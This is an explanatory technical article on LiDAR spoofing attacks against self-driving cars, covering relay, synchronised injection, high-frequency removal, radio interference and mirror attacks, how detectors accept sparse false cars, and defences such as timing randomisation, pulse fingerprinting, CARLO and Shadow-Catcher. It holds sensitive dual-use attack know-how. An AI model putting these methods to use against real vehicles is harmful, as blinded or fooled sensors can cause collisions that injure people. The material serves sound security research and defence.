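# LiDAR spoofing attacks on self-driving cars and the effect of camera-LiDAR fusion

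## How does a self-driving car use LiDAR and cameras to see other road users?

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) measures distance with laser pulses. Many self-driving cars carry both LiDAR sensors and cameras, and their software combines data from the two to locate other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. In a LiDAR spoofing attack, someone outside the car sends light into the LiDAR so that it reports false distances. The attacker aims either to make a nonexistent object appear, such as a stationary car in an empty lane (an injection attack), or to hide a real object (a removal attack). These attacks may cause an unnecessary emergency stop or a collision.

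The first LiDAR spoofing attack dates from 2015, according to *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023), a measurement study of nine LiDAR models. Much of the research since then has focused on whether camera-LiDAR fusion, which combines both sensors' data or detections into one description of the scene, protects the car. Whether it does depends on what each sensor measures and how the software uses the measurements, so this section starts with normal driving, without an attacker.

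### Distance from the travel time of light

The most common LiDAR today is the direct time-of-flight type. It fires a short laser pulse, waits for the reflection and measures the delay. The light has to go out and come back, so the distance *d* to the reflecting surface is half the distance the light covered:

d = cΔt / 2

Here *c* is the speed of light, about 300 million metres per second, and Δt is the delay. If a car is 20 m ahead, the pulse travels 40 m in all, which takes about 133 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). At 200 m, a distance such sensors can reach even in strong daylight, the delay is only 1.3 microseconds. Each nanosecond corresponds to 15 cm of range, so the timing has to be precise. The arrival time of the light is the only input to the formula that comes from outside the sensor, so light from any source that arrives earlier or later produces a different distance.

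A single pulse yields a single point. The sensor also has a record of the direction in which it fired: a horizontal angle θ (the azimuth) and a vertical angle φ (the altitude). Together with *d*, these fix the point's position relative to the sensor:

x = d cos φ cos θ, y = d cos φ sin θ, z = d sin φ

If the LiDAR sends a pulse straight ahead and 2° downwards, and measures 20 m to the surface that reflects it, the point lies 19.99 m in front of the sensor and 0.70 m below it. With the sensor on the roof, 1.8 m above the road, that point is 1.1 m off the ground and could well be on the back of a car. The sensor repeats this at many angles, and the 3D points it reports in one sweep form the point cloud.

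Point clouds thin out quickly with distance because neighbouring pulses leave the sensor at a fixed angle to each other and spread apart as they travel. For example, a sensor that fires every 0.2° horizontally and every 0.4° vertically lands roughly 280 pulses on the back of a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high at 20 m, but only about 30 at 60 m. A detector therefore has to be able to recognise a distant car from a few dozen points.

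LiDARs differ in how they cover those angles. The early automotive models rotate, and most of the early spoofing research tested one of them, the Velodyne VLP-16. Newer designs put the light detector and its electronics on one chip. Some steer the beam with a tiny moving mirror, and "flash" LiDARs light up their whole field of view at once. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* lists features that first-generation sensors lack, including timing randomisation, which varies when the sensor fires its pulses, and pulse fingerprinting, which marks the pulses so that the sensor can recognise its own. These features matter for security, but manufacturers also have an everyday use for them, which is to reduce interference between LiDARs on neighbouring cars.

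### What a camera gives and what it lacks

A camera image has finer detail than a point cloud, including colour and texture, so software can use it to read a traffic light or tell a cyclist from a signpost. The main cameras on Waymo's current robotaxis have 17 megapixels, according to Waymo (2026).

A single image contains no direct measurement of range, however. In the simplest model of a camera, a point with sideways offset X, height Y and distance Z lands in the image at

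u = fX / Z, v = fY / Z

where *f* is the focal length of the lens. Doubling X, Y and Z together leaves *u* and *v* unchanged. A car 1.8 m wide at 20 m therefore fills exactly as much of the picture as a double-size replica at 40 m. Each pixel fixes a direction, and the thing in that pixel could lie anywhere along it.

Software can often infer distance fairly well from a single camera image, using the familiar sizes of cars and the perspective of the road. Two cameras a known distance apart can do better by triangulation, though they become less precise with range. LiDAR measures distance directly. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) treats the sensors as complementary because the camera gives a dense picture in two dimensions, while the LiDAR gives full 3D positions for a sparse set of points.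 Waymo gives a similar reason for its short-range LiDARs, which let the software attach accurate distances to camera imagery near pedestrians and opening car doors. LiDAR also emits its own light, so it works in the dark.

### Sensors on the road in 2026

The companies running large American fleets disagree about whether a self-driving car needs LiDAR. Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 LiDARs and 6 radars, which measure distance and speed with radio waves (Waymo, 2024). The first vehicle with that system is the Ojai, and Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026) announced its first public trips in May. The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break* gives the same counts for the Ojai in service, compared with 29 cameras on the older Jaguar. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, put the whole Waymo fleet at roughly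 4,000 cars in October. Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, also combines cameras, radars and LiDARs (Zoox, 2025). Alvarez (2026), in *Zoox updates its robotaxi ahead of planned commercial launch later this year*, counted 40 sensors on the updated vehicle, including infrared ones, and Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026) reported in August that paid rides were a week away. Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, instead describes "a camera-only architecture", and its *About Self-Driving*, a page of the Model Y manual, names only cameras as the sensors behind the car's self-driving features. By mid-2026, Tesla had Robotaxi service in seven metropolitan areas and 1.48 million active subscriptions to its supervised driver-assistance system, according to its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). LiDAR spoofing can affect only cars that have LiDAR, which include Waymo's and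 Zoox's vehicles and a growing number of private cars, since Waymo notes that affordable LiDAR increasingly appears in consumer models.

### From points to detected objects

A point cloud is a list of coordinates. A program called a 3D object detector turns it into a list of road users. In current practice, the detector is a deep neural network trained on scenes in which people marked the objects by hand. For each object, it outputs a box, a class and a confidence score. The box usually takes seven numbers: three for the position of its centre, three for its length, width and height, and one for the direction the object faces. The class is a label such as "car" or "pedestrian". The confidence score typically runs from 0 to 1, and the software discards detections that score below a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold keeps more real objects but also lets through more that do not exist.

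Networks that process ordinary images are designed for a regular grid of pixels, but a point cloud has no grid and no natural order. Hallyburton and colleagues group LiDAR detectors into three families by how they handle this.

- **Bird's-eye view.** The software flattens the cloud onto a map of the ground as it would look from above, then processes the map much like a photograph. PIXOR is an example. Vehicles hardly ever overlap in this view, which makes them easier to separate, but some of the vertical detail goes.
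- **Voxels.** The software divides space into small cells (voxels, the 3D counterpart of pixels) and summarises the points in each cell before the network looks for objects. PointPillars, one of the detectors that attack researchers test most often, uses tall columns for its cells.
- **Raw points.** PointRCNN and similar networks take in the coordinates directly. They keep the exact position of every point, usually at the price of more computation.

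The boundaries between these families are not firm. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, for example, has no separate bird's-eye group but adds a hybrid group for methods that combine voxels with raw points. The choice of family matters for security because each one loses different information about the point cloud, so the same false points may affect each one differently.

### From detection to braking

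Detection is an early step in a self-driving car's processing. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences, describes the usual architecture as a series of modules, each of which works on the output of the one before.

First, the LiDAR completes a sweep and the cameras take their pictures. Detectors then locate the car ahead at 20.0 m in the point cloud and mark it with a rectangle in the image. Fusion combines these into one object, although designs differ in whether they merge raw data, intermediate network features or finished detections. The process repeats a tenth of a second later, when the car ahead is at 19.5 m.

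The tracker links the two detections and maintains a track, which is the estimated position and motion of one object, built up over many frames. The gap has shrunk by half a metre in a tenth of a second, so it is closing at 5 m/s. Real trackers use more than two frames because an error of half a metre in one of the two positions would change that speed by 5 m/s, enough to make a closing car look stationary relative to the follower. Prediction extends the track into the next few seconds. If nothing changes, the gap will be gone in about four seconds. Planning chooses a response, here to slow down and stay in lane, and control turns the plan into commands for the brakes, motor and steering. Localisation runs in parallel and works out the car's own position, from satellite signals or by matching the surroundings to a detailed map, so that the planner can assign each road user to a lane.

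The modules that process a false detection can weaken or strengthen an attack. They may not act on the detection, for instance because it lasts for only one frame or is too far away to require braking, and Zhang and colleagues stress that a successful attack on one component does not guarantee harm at the level of the whole car. However, the prediction module may turn a false object at medium distance into an expected collision close by. The survey does not cover end-to-end driving systems, in which a learned model maps sensor data to driving more directly, and its conclusions about separate modules may not apply to them.

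### Datasets, driving stacks and the counting of errors

Researchers rarely have access to a commercial robotaxi's software, so they test attacks using public datasets, commonly KITTI and nuScenes, and open-source driving stacks, commonly Baidu Apollo and Autoware. KITTI contains synchronised camera and LiDAR recordings from in and around the German city of Karlsruhe, with objects marked by 2D and 3D boxes. nuScenes is a later, larger dataset from Boston and Singapore that also includes radar and has cameras all round the vehicle. A driving stack is the full software from sensing to control. Apollo comes from the Chinese technology company Baidu, while Autoware originated at Nagoya University in Japan. The choice of dataset or stack can affect a study's findings. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* tested the same detector designs after training on different datasets, which earlier spoofing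 studies had not done, and found that the training data could significantly change how robust a detector appeared.

The marked boxes in a dataset serve as the ground truth. Researchers commonly judge whether a detection is correct by its intersection over union with the true box. This is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover together. KITTI requires at least 0.7 for cars. A false positive is a detection that matches no real object, and a false negative is a real object that the software does not detect.

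One mistake can count as both a false positive and a false negative. Suppose the detector gets the size of a 4 m car right but places it 1 m too far away. The predicted and true boxes share 3 m of length and cover 5 m between them, so the score is 0.6. Under KITTI's rule, the detection counts as a false positive and the real car as a false negative, even though only the distance is slightly wrong. Hallyburton and colleagues introduced the term "translation outcome" for attacks that move a real object's box in this way. An attack can move the box of the target vehicle, the other road user whose detection the attacker exploits, by far more than a metre. A box that jumps towards the victim vehicle, the car whose sensors are under attack, may trigger emergency braking, and one that jumps away may lead to a crash.

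The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the intended wrong detection, such as a car that isn't there. Some studies count each frame as an attempt, while others count a whole simulated drive. A high per-frame rate doesn't necessarily mean that the car ever brakes.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker must know beforehand. A white-box attack requires knowledge of the inner workings of the victim's detector, including the network's numerical weights, and typically uses them to calculate the most damaging arrangement of points. A black-box attack needs no knowledge of the perception software, so it is the more realistic threat to a commercial fleet whose code is secret, but it may still need a lot of information about the sensor. Many spoofing methods depend on predicting when and where the LiDAR will fire next, and *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* classes those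 as white-box with respect to the LiDAR, even if the attacker has never seen the car's software.

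## How can a laser make a LiDAR report points that are not there?

A LiDAR measures distance by the arrival time of light, so an attacker with a suitable laser can make it report false distances. How much the attacker gains depends mainly on whether they can predict when the sensor will fire its next pulse.

### Why a false pulse passes for an echo

After each pulse, the sensor detects light for a short period called the receive window, whose length sets the maximum range. Any light of the right colour that reaches the detector during this window produces an electrical spike, and in a basic design the spike carries no information about which laser the light came from. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026) start from this weakness in their paper on a spoofing-resistant LiDAR chip, *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*.

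The false pulse is also usually stronger than a real echo, because the attacker's light reaches the sensor directly, while an echo is only the small fraction of the sensor's own pulse that a surface scatters back. The VLP-16 has a mode that keeps only the strongest return from each pulse. In that mode, each injected point replaces the real point in the same direction. This is why injection and removal attacks can use much the same equipment.

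The attacker can change a point's distance but not its angle, because the sensor assigns each return to the direction in which it fired. To imitate the back of a car, the attacker has to get the delay right for each direction the car would cover.

### Relaying the sensor's own pulse

The simplest method is to catch one of the sensor's pulses and send it back late. Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues did this in 2015 to an ibeo LUX 3, an early automotive LiDAR, as described in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*. The sensor faced a laboratory wall 1 m away. During the relay, the sensor also reported echoes 20 m and 50 m away. When the researchers added an adjustable delay and repeated the pulse, copies of the wall appeared at roughly 40, 50 and 70 m.

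This sensor can record up to three echoes per pulse, so the real wall stayed in the data and the copies showed up as second and third echoes. The built-in tracking software classed the copies as large unknown objects and sometimes as cars, but it tracked them poorly and registered one copy as three new objects in under half a second. All the tests were indoors with nothing moving.

A relay has a built-in limit. If the attacker is at distance *D* from the sensor and adds a delay τ, the false point appears at

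d = D + cτ / 2

If the attacker is 30 m away, an immediate reply creates a point at 30 m, and a reply delayed by 100 nanoseconds creates one at 45 m. To create a point at 15 m, the attacker would have to reply 100 nanoseconds before the pulse arrived. In practice, even without any deliberate delay, Petit and colleagues could not get a false echo nearer than 20 m. They attributed this to a 64-nanosecond lag in their cables and circuits, although by the formula above that explains only about 10 m.

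The false object therefore always appears directly behind the attacker, as seen from the LiDAR. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Illusion and Dazzle* that this makes the attacker the victim vehicle's nearest obstacle. Relays may still matter for flash LiDARs, however. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* reports that a relay against one such sensor, the Leddar Pixell, moved an entire row of measurements much farther away, which could hide real objects there.

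### Predicting the next pulse

Shin and colleagues got round the limit by exploiting the VLP-16's regular timing. The sensor rotates at a constant speed and fires at constant intervals, so an attacker who detects one pulse can work out when later ones will follow. The attacker times the false pulse for a later pulse rather than the one just received, and can send it early, so τ can in effect be negative. With their equipment 12 m from the sensor, the researchers produced false points between the two.

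In synchronised spoofing, the attacker needs a detector to pick up the sensor's light and must know the sensor's scan pattern in advance, meaning the order and timing in which it fires in each direction. With both, the attacker can in principle set the distance of every point separately.

Shin and colleagues never produced more than ten fake points at a time, because the VLP-16 accepted their light only while it faced within about 2° of them. They calculated that the sensor could meet its specification with a much narrower acceptance angle of 0.0048°. At 55 m, roughly the braking distance from 60 mph, ten points across 2° would span 1.9 m, about the width of a car.

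The same paper introduced a cruder attack, saturation, in which strong continuous light overwhelms the detector. The attack blinded the VLP-16 in one direction and erased a 40 cm-wide (approximately) metal plate from the point cloud. When the light struck the sensor's curved glass cover at an angle, false points also appeared in directions away from the source, probably because the cover bent or reflected the light.

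Shin and colleagues proposed two countermeasures that later became important. The sensor could make small random changes to its firing interval, or it could give its pulses random shapes and check them on return. They noted that even with random shapes, an attacker could still copy each pulse and send it back late, as in the earlier relay attack and with the same limit on distance.

### From ten points to thousands

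The number of points attackers could inject grew quickly after 2017. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reproduced the attack on the same model of sensor and reached about 60 stable points. Sun, Cao and colleagues reached about 200 in 2020, and later studies adopted that figure as the standard measure of an attacker's capability. Both papers also assumed that the attacker could arrange the points in a specific shape worked out beforehand, an assumption Shin and colleagues had not needed.

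The next big advance was a removal attack, which is easier because the points do not have to form any shape. Most LiDARs discard returns from very short distances, where their measurements are unreliable. *You Can't See Me* (2022) used synchronised pulses to move real points into that zone, so the sensor discarded them. The attack removed around 4,000 points, enough to hide a pedestrian. It relied on the sensor's constant rotation speed and firing sequence, which manufacturers often publish in their datasheets.

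That count fell to under 1,800 outdoors, and the researchers attributed the drop to lighting. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* disputes this. It reports using better optics and electronics to inject more than 6,000 points into a VLP-16 indoors and more than 6,500 outdoors in daylight at a distance of 10 m, over an arc of more than 80°. The paper suggests that the beam in the earlier work may have spread out too much. If so, the low counts of earlier years were due more to the attackers' equipment than to any resistance in the sensor.

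The higher numbers also changed what an attack has to do. A real car close ahead returns about 2,000 points across 15°. An attacker who can fake only 200 points across 8° can't reproduce that and has to find a sparse arrangement that a detector still classifies as a car, while one who can fake 6,000 points can copy the car. But all of these figures come from the VLP-16, a LiDAR model from 2016.

### Can an attacker draw a chosen shape?

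*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* uses the term "chosen-pattern injection" for the ability to inject a shape selected in advance. Earlier injection studies had assumed this ability without demonstrating or measuring it. The paper demonstrated it on the VLP-16 by injecting recognisable cars, people and lettering.

They also measured how far the points missed their intended positions. Individual points were off by around 10 cm within a frame, and the whole shape jumped back and forth by around 35 cm between frames. Their model of an injected point is

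x′ = x + (δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃) · x / |x|

where x is the intended position relative to the sensor and x / |x| is the direction of the beam. The terms δ₁ and δ₂ are the errors within and between frames. The third, δ₃, is the error that a sensor adds if it varies its firing times. All three act only along the beam. Hallyburton and colleagues had instead added noise along the car's forward, sideways and vertical axes. According to the newer study, that overstated the errors and generally made attacks look less successful than they would be.

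Three of the study's nine LiDARs were first-generation and six were newer. The researchers counted injected and removed points on seven of them, two first-generation and five newer. They used synchronised injection on the first-generation sensors and pulses at random moments on the newer ones.

| LiDAR | Relevant feature | Points injected | Points removed by high-frequency pulses |
|---|---|---|---|
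| VLP-16 (first generation) | One laser at a time | 6,523 | 5,358 |
| VLP-32c (first generation) | Two lasers at once | 9,711 | 8,778 |
| Helios 5515 | Timing randomisation | 3,203 | 4,108 |
| Horizon | Timing randomisation | 19,182 | about 19,200 |
| RealSense L515 | Timing randomisation | 321 | about 206,000 |
| OS1-32 | Timing randomisation, rare wavelength | 28 | 28 |
| XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | 113 | 113 |

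Injecting a chosen pattern of points worked only on the VLP-16. The VLP-32c reported more false points, but it fires two lasers together and a false pulse reaches both receivers, so the points came in pairs at the same distance. The OS1-32 reported few false points mainly because it uses an unusual laser wavelength, and the researchers could not buy a powerful enough source at that wavelength. Its security features had little to do with the low count.

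On the other newer sensors, timing randomisation prevented the attacker from staying synchronised. It makes the attacker's timing prediction wrong by an unknown amount, and every 10 nanoseconds of error moves the false point by 1.5 m. The measured timing variation corresponded to a typical error of 1.5 m on the Helios, 26 m on the Horizon and 110 m on the Pixell. Even a 1.5 m error is enough to scatter the false points meant to form the back of a car along the road. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which uses false points to disrupt a vehicle's estimate of its own position, still depends on a known scan pattern, and its authors expect it to be less effective against sensors with these features.

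With pulse fingerprinting, the XT32 sends two pulses for each measurement and appears to accept a return only if the gap between them is right. The manufacturer does not document this, so researchers inferred it from the signal. An attacker who cannot predict the gap can match it only by chance, which happened for about 100 points.

To test how much this affects the software, the researchers simulated a false car at 15 distances from 0 to 14 m in a KITTI scene. They tested five detectors trained on KITTI, and trained one of them, PointPillars, on four other datasets. An attack counted as successful if any detection overlapped the intended position at all, a much looser test than KITTI's own. Without timing randomisation, the five KITTI-trained detectors reported the false car in 80% to 100% of cases. With randomisation, the averages fell to between 16% and 34%.

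The training data mattered more than the choice of detector. Under timing randomisation, PointPillars reported the false car in 10% of cases on average when trained on Apollo's data, but in 100% when trained on nuScenes. More randomisation did not always help. The KITTI-trained version reported the false car in 2% of cases with the Helios's small variation and 60% with the Pixell's very large one, which is hard to reconcile with the authors' advice to randomise as strongly as possible.

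Fingerprinting at the XT32's level barely affected injection. Keeping only 100 randomly chosen points of the false car lowered the success rate by 3% on average, because detectors also have to recognise real cars from sparse points.

### High-frequency removal

Randomised timing protects a sensor only against attacks that depend on knowing the timing. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* also introduced high-frequency removal, which works without that knowledge. The attacker sends pulses faster than the LiDAR fires, so at least one falls into every receive window, whenever it opens. Each affected point then moves to a random distance along its beam, or vanishes if that distance is outside the sensor's range. Vanishing points probably explain the L515's odd result in the table, since its range is only 9 m and most random distances would lie beyond it.

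The attacker gives up control over the shape the points form, which is needed to inject a fake object but not to remove a real one. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the resulting point cloud as almost random noise, with no structure that software could use to recover the original scene. In a physical test using the earlier study's setup, Apollo's version of PointPillars detected none of the five real cars in front of the sensor in any of the 100 frames, which covered about ten seconds.

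Timing randomisation offered some protection, but not enough to prevent crashes. In the simulated scenes, the removal success rate was on average 35% lower for the Helios than for the VLP-16. In a driving simulator using the Helios's measured weakness, a car running the Apollo driving stack approached a stationary sedan at 40 km/h and hit it in up to ten out of ten trials with the attack, and in none without it.

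With the XT32's fingerprinting, no trial ended in a collision, and the removal success rate against detectors fell by 63% on average. Removal differs from injection in how many points the attacker must affect. A hundred stray points can be enough for a detector to report a car, but a car that returns thousands of points can lose a hundred and still be detected.

Detectors face a similar trade-off. The versions of PointPillars trained on nuScenes and Lyft data could recognise a car from as few as ten points, which made them hard to blind but easy to fool with a false car. The versions trained on Waymo and Apollo data were easier to blind.

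These results provide only limited evidence about robotaxis. The researchers could not obtain the LiDARs that Waymo builds for its own cars, and they tested no sensor that works at the longer wavelength of 1,550 nm. They also did not attack a moving vehicle, although Sato and colleagues, from the same research group, did so in 2025.

### The search for a better fingerprint

The XT32's good result did not last, because the 2025 work also included an adaptive attack that, according to Nonaka and colleagues, defeats timing-based fingerprints. The attack sends false pulses so fast that, by chance, some pairs have a gap close enough to the expected one for the sensor to accept them.

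Sending more pulses per measurement would make a fingerprint harder for an attacker to match, but eye-safety rules cap the total laser power. If the sensor splits that power among N pulses, its range falls by a factor of roughly √N, so four pulses would cut it by about half.

Nonaka and colleagues keep two pulses and vary their relative strength as well as the gap. For each measurement, their design picks a random gap Δt and a random amplitude ratio r, and accepts a returning pair only if both measured values are close to those it sent:

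|Δt′ − Δt| ≤ τ and |r′ − r| ≤ ε

Here τ and ε are the permitted errors. Both pulses travel the same path and hit the same surface, so they lose the same share of their energy and the ratio does not change. In an indoor test with a pedestrian 40 m away, high-frequency pulses ruined every measurement when the check was not used. With the check, 73% of the point cloud survived and the pedestrian remained visible.

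The researchers scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the amplitude check to the recordings afterwards, rather than having the chip do it live. They acknowledge that stopping an attacker who relays the sensor's own pulses would require a different countermeasure. Shin and colleagues had given a similar warning nine years earlier.

### Interference and mirrors

Attackers can also disrupt a LiDAR with radio waves instead of a laser. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) aimed radio-frequency interference at five commercial LiDARs. The wiring inside a LiDAR can act as an antenna, and the effect depends on which component picks up the signal. In the receiving circuit, the interference shifted distance measurements by up to 10 cm or drowned out real echoes. In the VLP-16's temperature sensor, it produced readings that swung between −200 and 150 °C, which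 can cause the LiDAR's fault protection to discard valid points. Interference with the part that monitors the motor shut down two of the five models until someone restarted them.

Jin and colleagues also shaped the interference to look like echoes, which let them inject over 16,000 points into a VLP-16 and form a false wall almost all the way round it. They describe this as five times the best laser result, which they put at under 3,000 points, but it is about two and a half times the 6,523 in the table above. They also injected a pedestrian shape into both the VLP-16 and the RS-16, a sensor they list as having timing randomisation. Timing randomisation may therefore not prevent attackers from injecting chosen patterns on every model that has it.

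Radio interference needs little aiming, but it works only at short range. Point removal worked from at most 5.5 m away, and sensor shutdown from 30 to 50 cm. On a test car moving at under 10 km/h, the attack hid a closely following vehicle in 436 of 500 frames. The researchers have not tested it on a commercial self-driving car.

Mirrors require no transmitter of any kind. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, showed that an ordinary flat mirror can both add and remove objects. If a mirror deflects the beam away from the sensor, no echo returns and whatever lies behind the mirror disappears. If the deflected beam hits another object and comes back by the same route, the LiDAR measures the full length of the path:

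d = d(LiDAR to mirror) + d(mirror to object)

When a mirror deflects a LiDAR beam onto an object, the sensor places the point in the beam's original direction, at the combined distance to the mirror and on to the object, as if the beam had gone straight through the mirror. If the mirror is 8 m from the sensor and the object is 5 m from the mirror, a phantom appears 13 m from the sensor. The object can be the victim vehicle itself, reflected by a mirror at a street corner.

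Yahia and colleagues confirmed the geometry outdoors with a modern 128-channel Ouster LiDAR. On an experimental vehicle running the Autoware driving stack, the phantom points caused false emergency braking. Timing randomisation and pulse fingerprinting should not help against this attack, since the returning light is the sensor's own.

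## How do a few dozen false points become a false car?

Object detectors classify a few dozen points as a car because many real cars return no more than that. In *Shadow-Catcher*, Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020) counted the points inside the marked boxes in KITTI and found that the average number per box falls steeply with distance.

| Distance from the LiDAR | Average points per car | Average points per pedestrian |
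|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 4,858 | 1,187 |
| 5–10 m | 2,040 | 455 |
| 10–15 m | 865 | 207 |
| 20–25 m | 208 | 62 |
| 25–30 m | 117 | 42 |
| 45–50 m | 36 | 16 |

A detector that required 2,000 points to recognise a car would miss most cars more than 10 m away. It could in principle adjust the requirement for distance, to about 2,000 points at 7 m but only 36 at 50 m. Experiments published between 2019 and 2022 showed that common detectors did not make this adjustment. The early attacks therefore aimed to create a false car a few metres ahead, where it is most likely to affect the victim vehicle's driving.

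### A calculated attack on Apollo

*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) was the first study to test whether self-driving software would detect injected points as an object. It used Baidu Apollo, which detected objects from a bird's-eye view of the points. Apollo divided the ground into a 512-by-512 grid and summarised the points in each cell with eight numbers, such as the greatest height and the number of points. A neural network then estimated how likely each cell was to be part of an obstacle, and the software grouped the likely cells into objects.

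The researchers first tried replaying recorded false points. They recorded the points from a VLP-16 indoors and added them to point clouds that Baidu had collected on roads in Sunnyvale, California. They used the recordings unchanged, then placed them at 100 angles around the car, then tried 100 random shapes of 160 points each. Apollo reported no false obstacle in any of these tests. The researchers thought the points were too few and covered too narrow an angle.

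They then treated the placement of the points as an optimisation problem. This was a white-box attack, so they could calculate how a small change in the false points would affect the network's output. In outline, they solved

minimise L(x ⊕ t′; M), with t′ in A

where x is the grid for the real scene, t′ is the grid for the false points, ⊕ merges the two, and M is the network. A is the set of patterns that the laser equipment can produce. The loss L is low when the network rates the cells at the chosen location as an obstacle. The researchers did not move points individually. They rotated a recorded pattern around the sensor, shifted it nearer or farther, and stretched it vertically, which kept it within what the equipment could do.

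A standard optimiser, which follows the slope of L downhill, often got stuck because L was bumpy at a small scale and almost flat at a large one. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* reports that starting the search from many positions raised the average success rate across patterns of 20, 40 and 60 points from 18.9% to 43.3%. With 60 points, the attack succeeded in about 75% of 300 test frames. Patterns calculated for one frame also tended to work for the next 15 frames, or about 1.5 seconds.

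Real points also contributed to the false obstacles. In one successful attack with 20 false points, the obstacle that Apollo reported contained 283 points, including reflections from the road. The software had grouped parts of the road surface with the false points because the bird's-eye grid had discarded much of the height information. The researchers suggested filtering out ground points before this step.

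However, the researchers needed full access to the network, and they tested the attack on recorded road data rather than on a moving car. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) used the same method to produce 20 patterns that fooled a later version of Apollo, but none of them fooled two other detectors, PointPillars and PointRCNN.

### Detectors that ignore occlusion

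Sun and colleagues looked for a weakness that different detectors share. A real car can return few points because it is far away or because another object blocks the sensor's view of it (occlusion). The sparse pattern makes sense only in those situations. If the same points appear 6 m ahead with nothing in the way, they cannot come from a whole car, because its surface would have reflected many more beams.

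To test whether detectors use this context, the researchers took the points of a partly hidden car from each of 100 KITTI scenes and moved them to 5 to 8 m in front of the sensor, with nothing in between. They did the same with 100 cars that were more than 30 m away. They tested one detector from each of the three families: Apollo 5.0 for bird's-eye view, PointPillars for voxels and PointRCNN for raw points. All three detected every moved car. In 99.5% of cases, the confidence score changed by less than 10% for the hidden cars and less than 7.5% for the distant ones.

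Sun and colleagues attribute this to the way detectors work. A detector has to draw a box around a whole car even if only part of it is visible. Its network mostly combines information from neighbouring parts of space, but a partly hidden car may be several metres behind the object blocking it. The network therefore learns to recognise the visible part without checking that something is hiding the rest. Designers also want a detector to recognise a car wherever it is, so many detectors make little use of absolute position. PointRCNN, for example, describes points relative to the centre of a candidate box.

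More recent work suggests that some parts of the fragment matter much more than others. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) mapped which regions of a nearby car most influence PointPillars and SECOND, another voxel detector. The influence was concentrated along the edges and corners of the box, and some points near the middle made a detection less likely. The study was about hiding cars, but the result may also help explain why a detector can report a car from so few points.

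The occlusion weakness made a black-box attack possible. An attacker no longer had to calculate a pattern for a particular network, because the sparse pattern of a real car would work. Sun and colleagues took such patterns from KITTI and generated others by simulating a LiDAR scan of a computer model of a car. In tests on about 15,000 KITTI point clouds, the success rate was above 80% on all three detectors once the pattern had more than 60 points, and it levelled off at around 85% above 80 points. One pattern of only 38 points worked on all three. The success rate was still around 70% with position errors of about 10 cm.

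Nearly all of these tests were digital. The researchers produced only two of the patterns with a real laser, in a laboratory, then inserted the recorded points into KITTI scenes. Those patterns succeeded in 75% to 98% of cases, depending on the detector. Unshaped laser recordings, which had failed against Apollo in 2019, worked much better on Apollo 5.0 than on the other two detectors.

Retraining helped only a little. When the researchers added false cars to the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 83.6% to 70.1% on PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% on PointRCNN. However, both detectors became more than 10% worse at detecting the real cars that KITTI classes as hard, many of which are heavily occluded. This is a serious drawback, since a detector trained to reject sparse patterns may also miss real cars that are partly hidden.

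### Checking whether an object is solid

An alternative is to leave the detector alone and check its output against the physics of the sensor. Sun and colleagues proposed a check of this kind, called CARLO, which measures how many laser beams seem to have passed through a detected object. It first calculates

g = N(behind) / N(total)

where N(total) is the number of points in all the directions that the box covers, and N(behind) is the number that lie beyond the box. Suppose 2,000 beams point towards the box, 60 of them return false points inside it, and the rest reach the road or buildings behind. Then g is 1,940 / 2,000, or 0.97. A real car blocks most of the beams, so its value is much lower.

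This calculation takes about 5 milliseconds per box, but points from the ground make some cases unclear. For those, CARLO divides the box into 25 cm cubes and calculates the fraction that the beams crossed. Beams cross much of a false car's box but less of a real car's, because the car's near side shields most of its interior. The fractions for real and false cars did not overlap in the researchers' data, but this second calculation takes about 100 milliseconds per car, roughly as long as detection. Using it only for the unclear cases reduces the average to 8.5 milliseconds.

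CARLO reduced the average success rate of the black-box attack from around 80% to 5.5%. At least 99.5% of the objects it rejected were false, and the few real cars it rejected were all at least 40 m away. It also remained effective against an attacker who knew how it worked and tried to make the detector draw a smaller box around the false points.

The same paper proposed sequential view fusion (SVF), which builds the check into the detector. SVF first arranges the points as a picture from the LiDAR's viewpoint. In this front view, a hidden car appears next to the object hiding it, and the points of a sparse false car are scattered among background points. One network uses the picture to estimate how likely each point is to belong to a vehicle, and the 3D detector then receives the points with these estimates.

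Earlier detectors had also combined a front view with a 3D view, but the two that the researchers rebuilt were as easy to fool as plain PointPillars because the 3D information dominated the result. SVF reduced the average attack success rate to about 2.3%, but it requires retraining and slightly reduced accuracy when there was no attack. On KITTI's moderate category, for example, the average precision of PointPillars fell from 76.9% to 74.1%.

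Hau and colleagues designed Shadow-Catcher partly because they expected CARLO to struggle with smaller objects. A pedestrian in KITTI returns 206 points on average, about as many as attackers could inject at the time, so a false pedestrian may be as dense as a real one. Shadow-Catcher instead checks the space behind the object. A solid object blocks the LiDAR beams and leaves a shadow, a region without points. The researchers found one behind 597 of 607 objects in 120 KITTI scenes.

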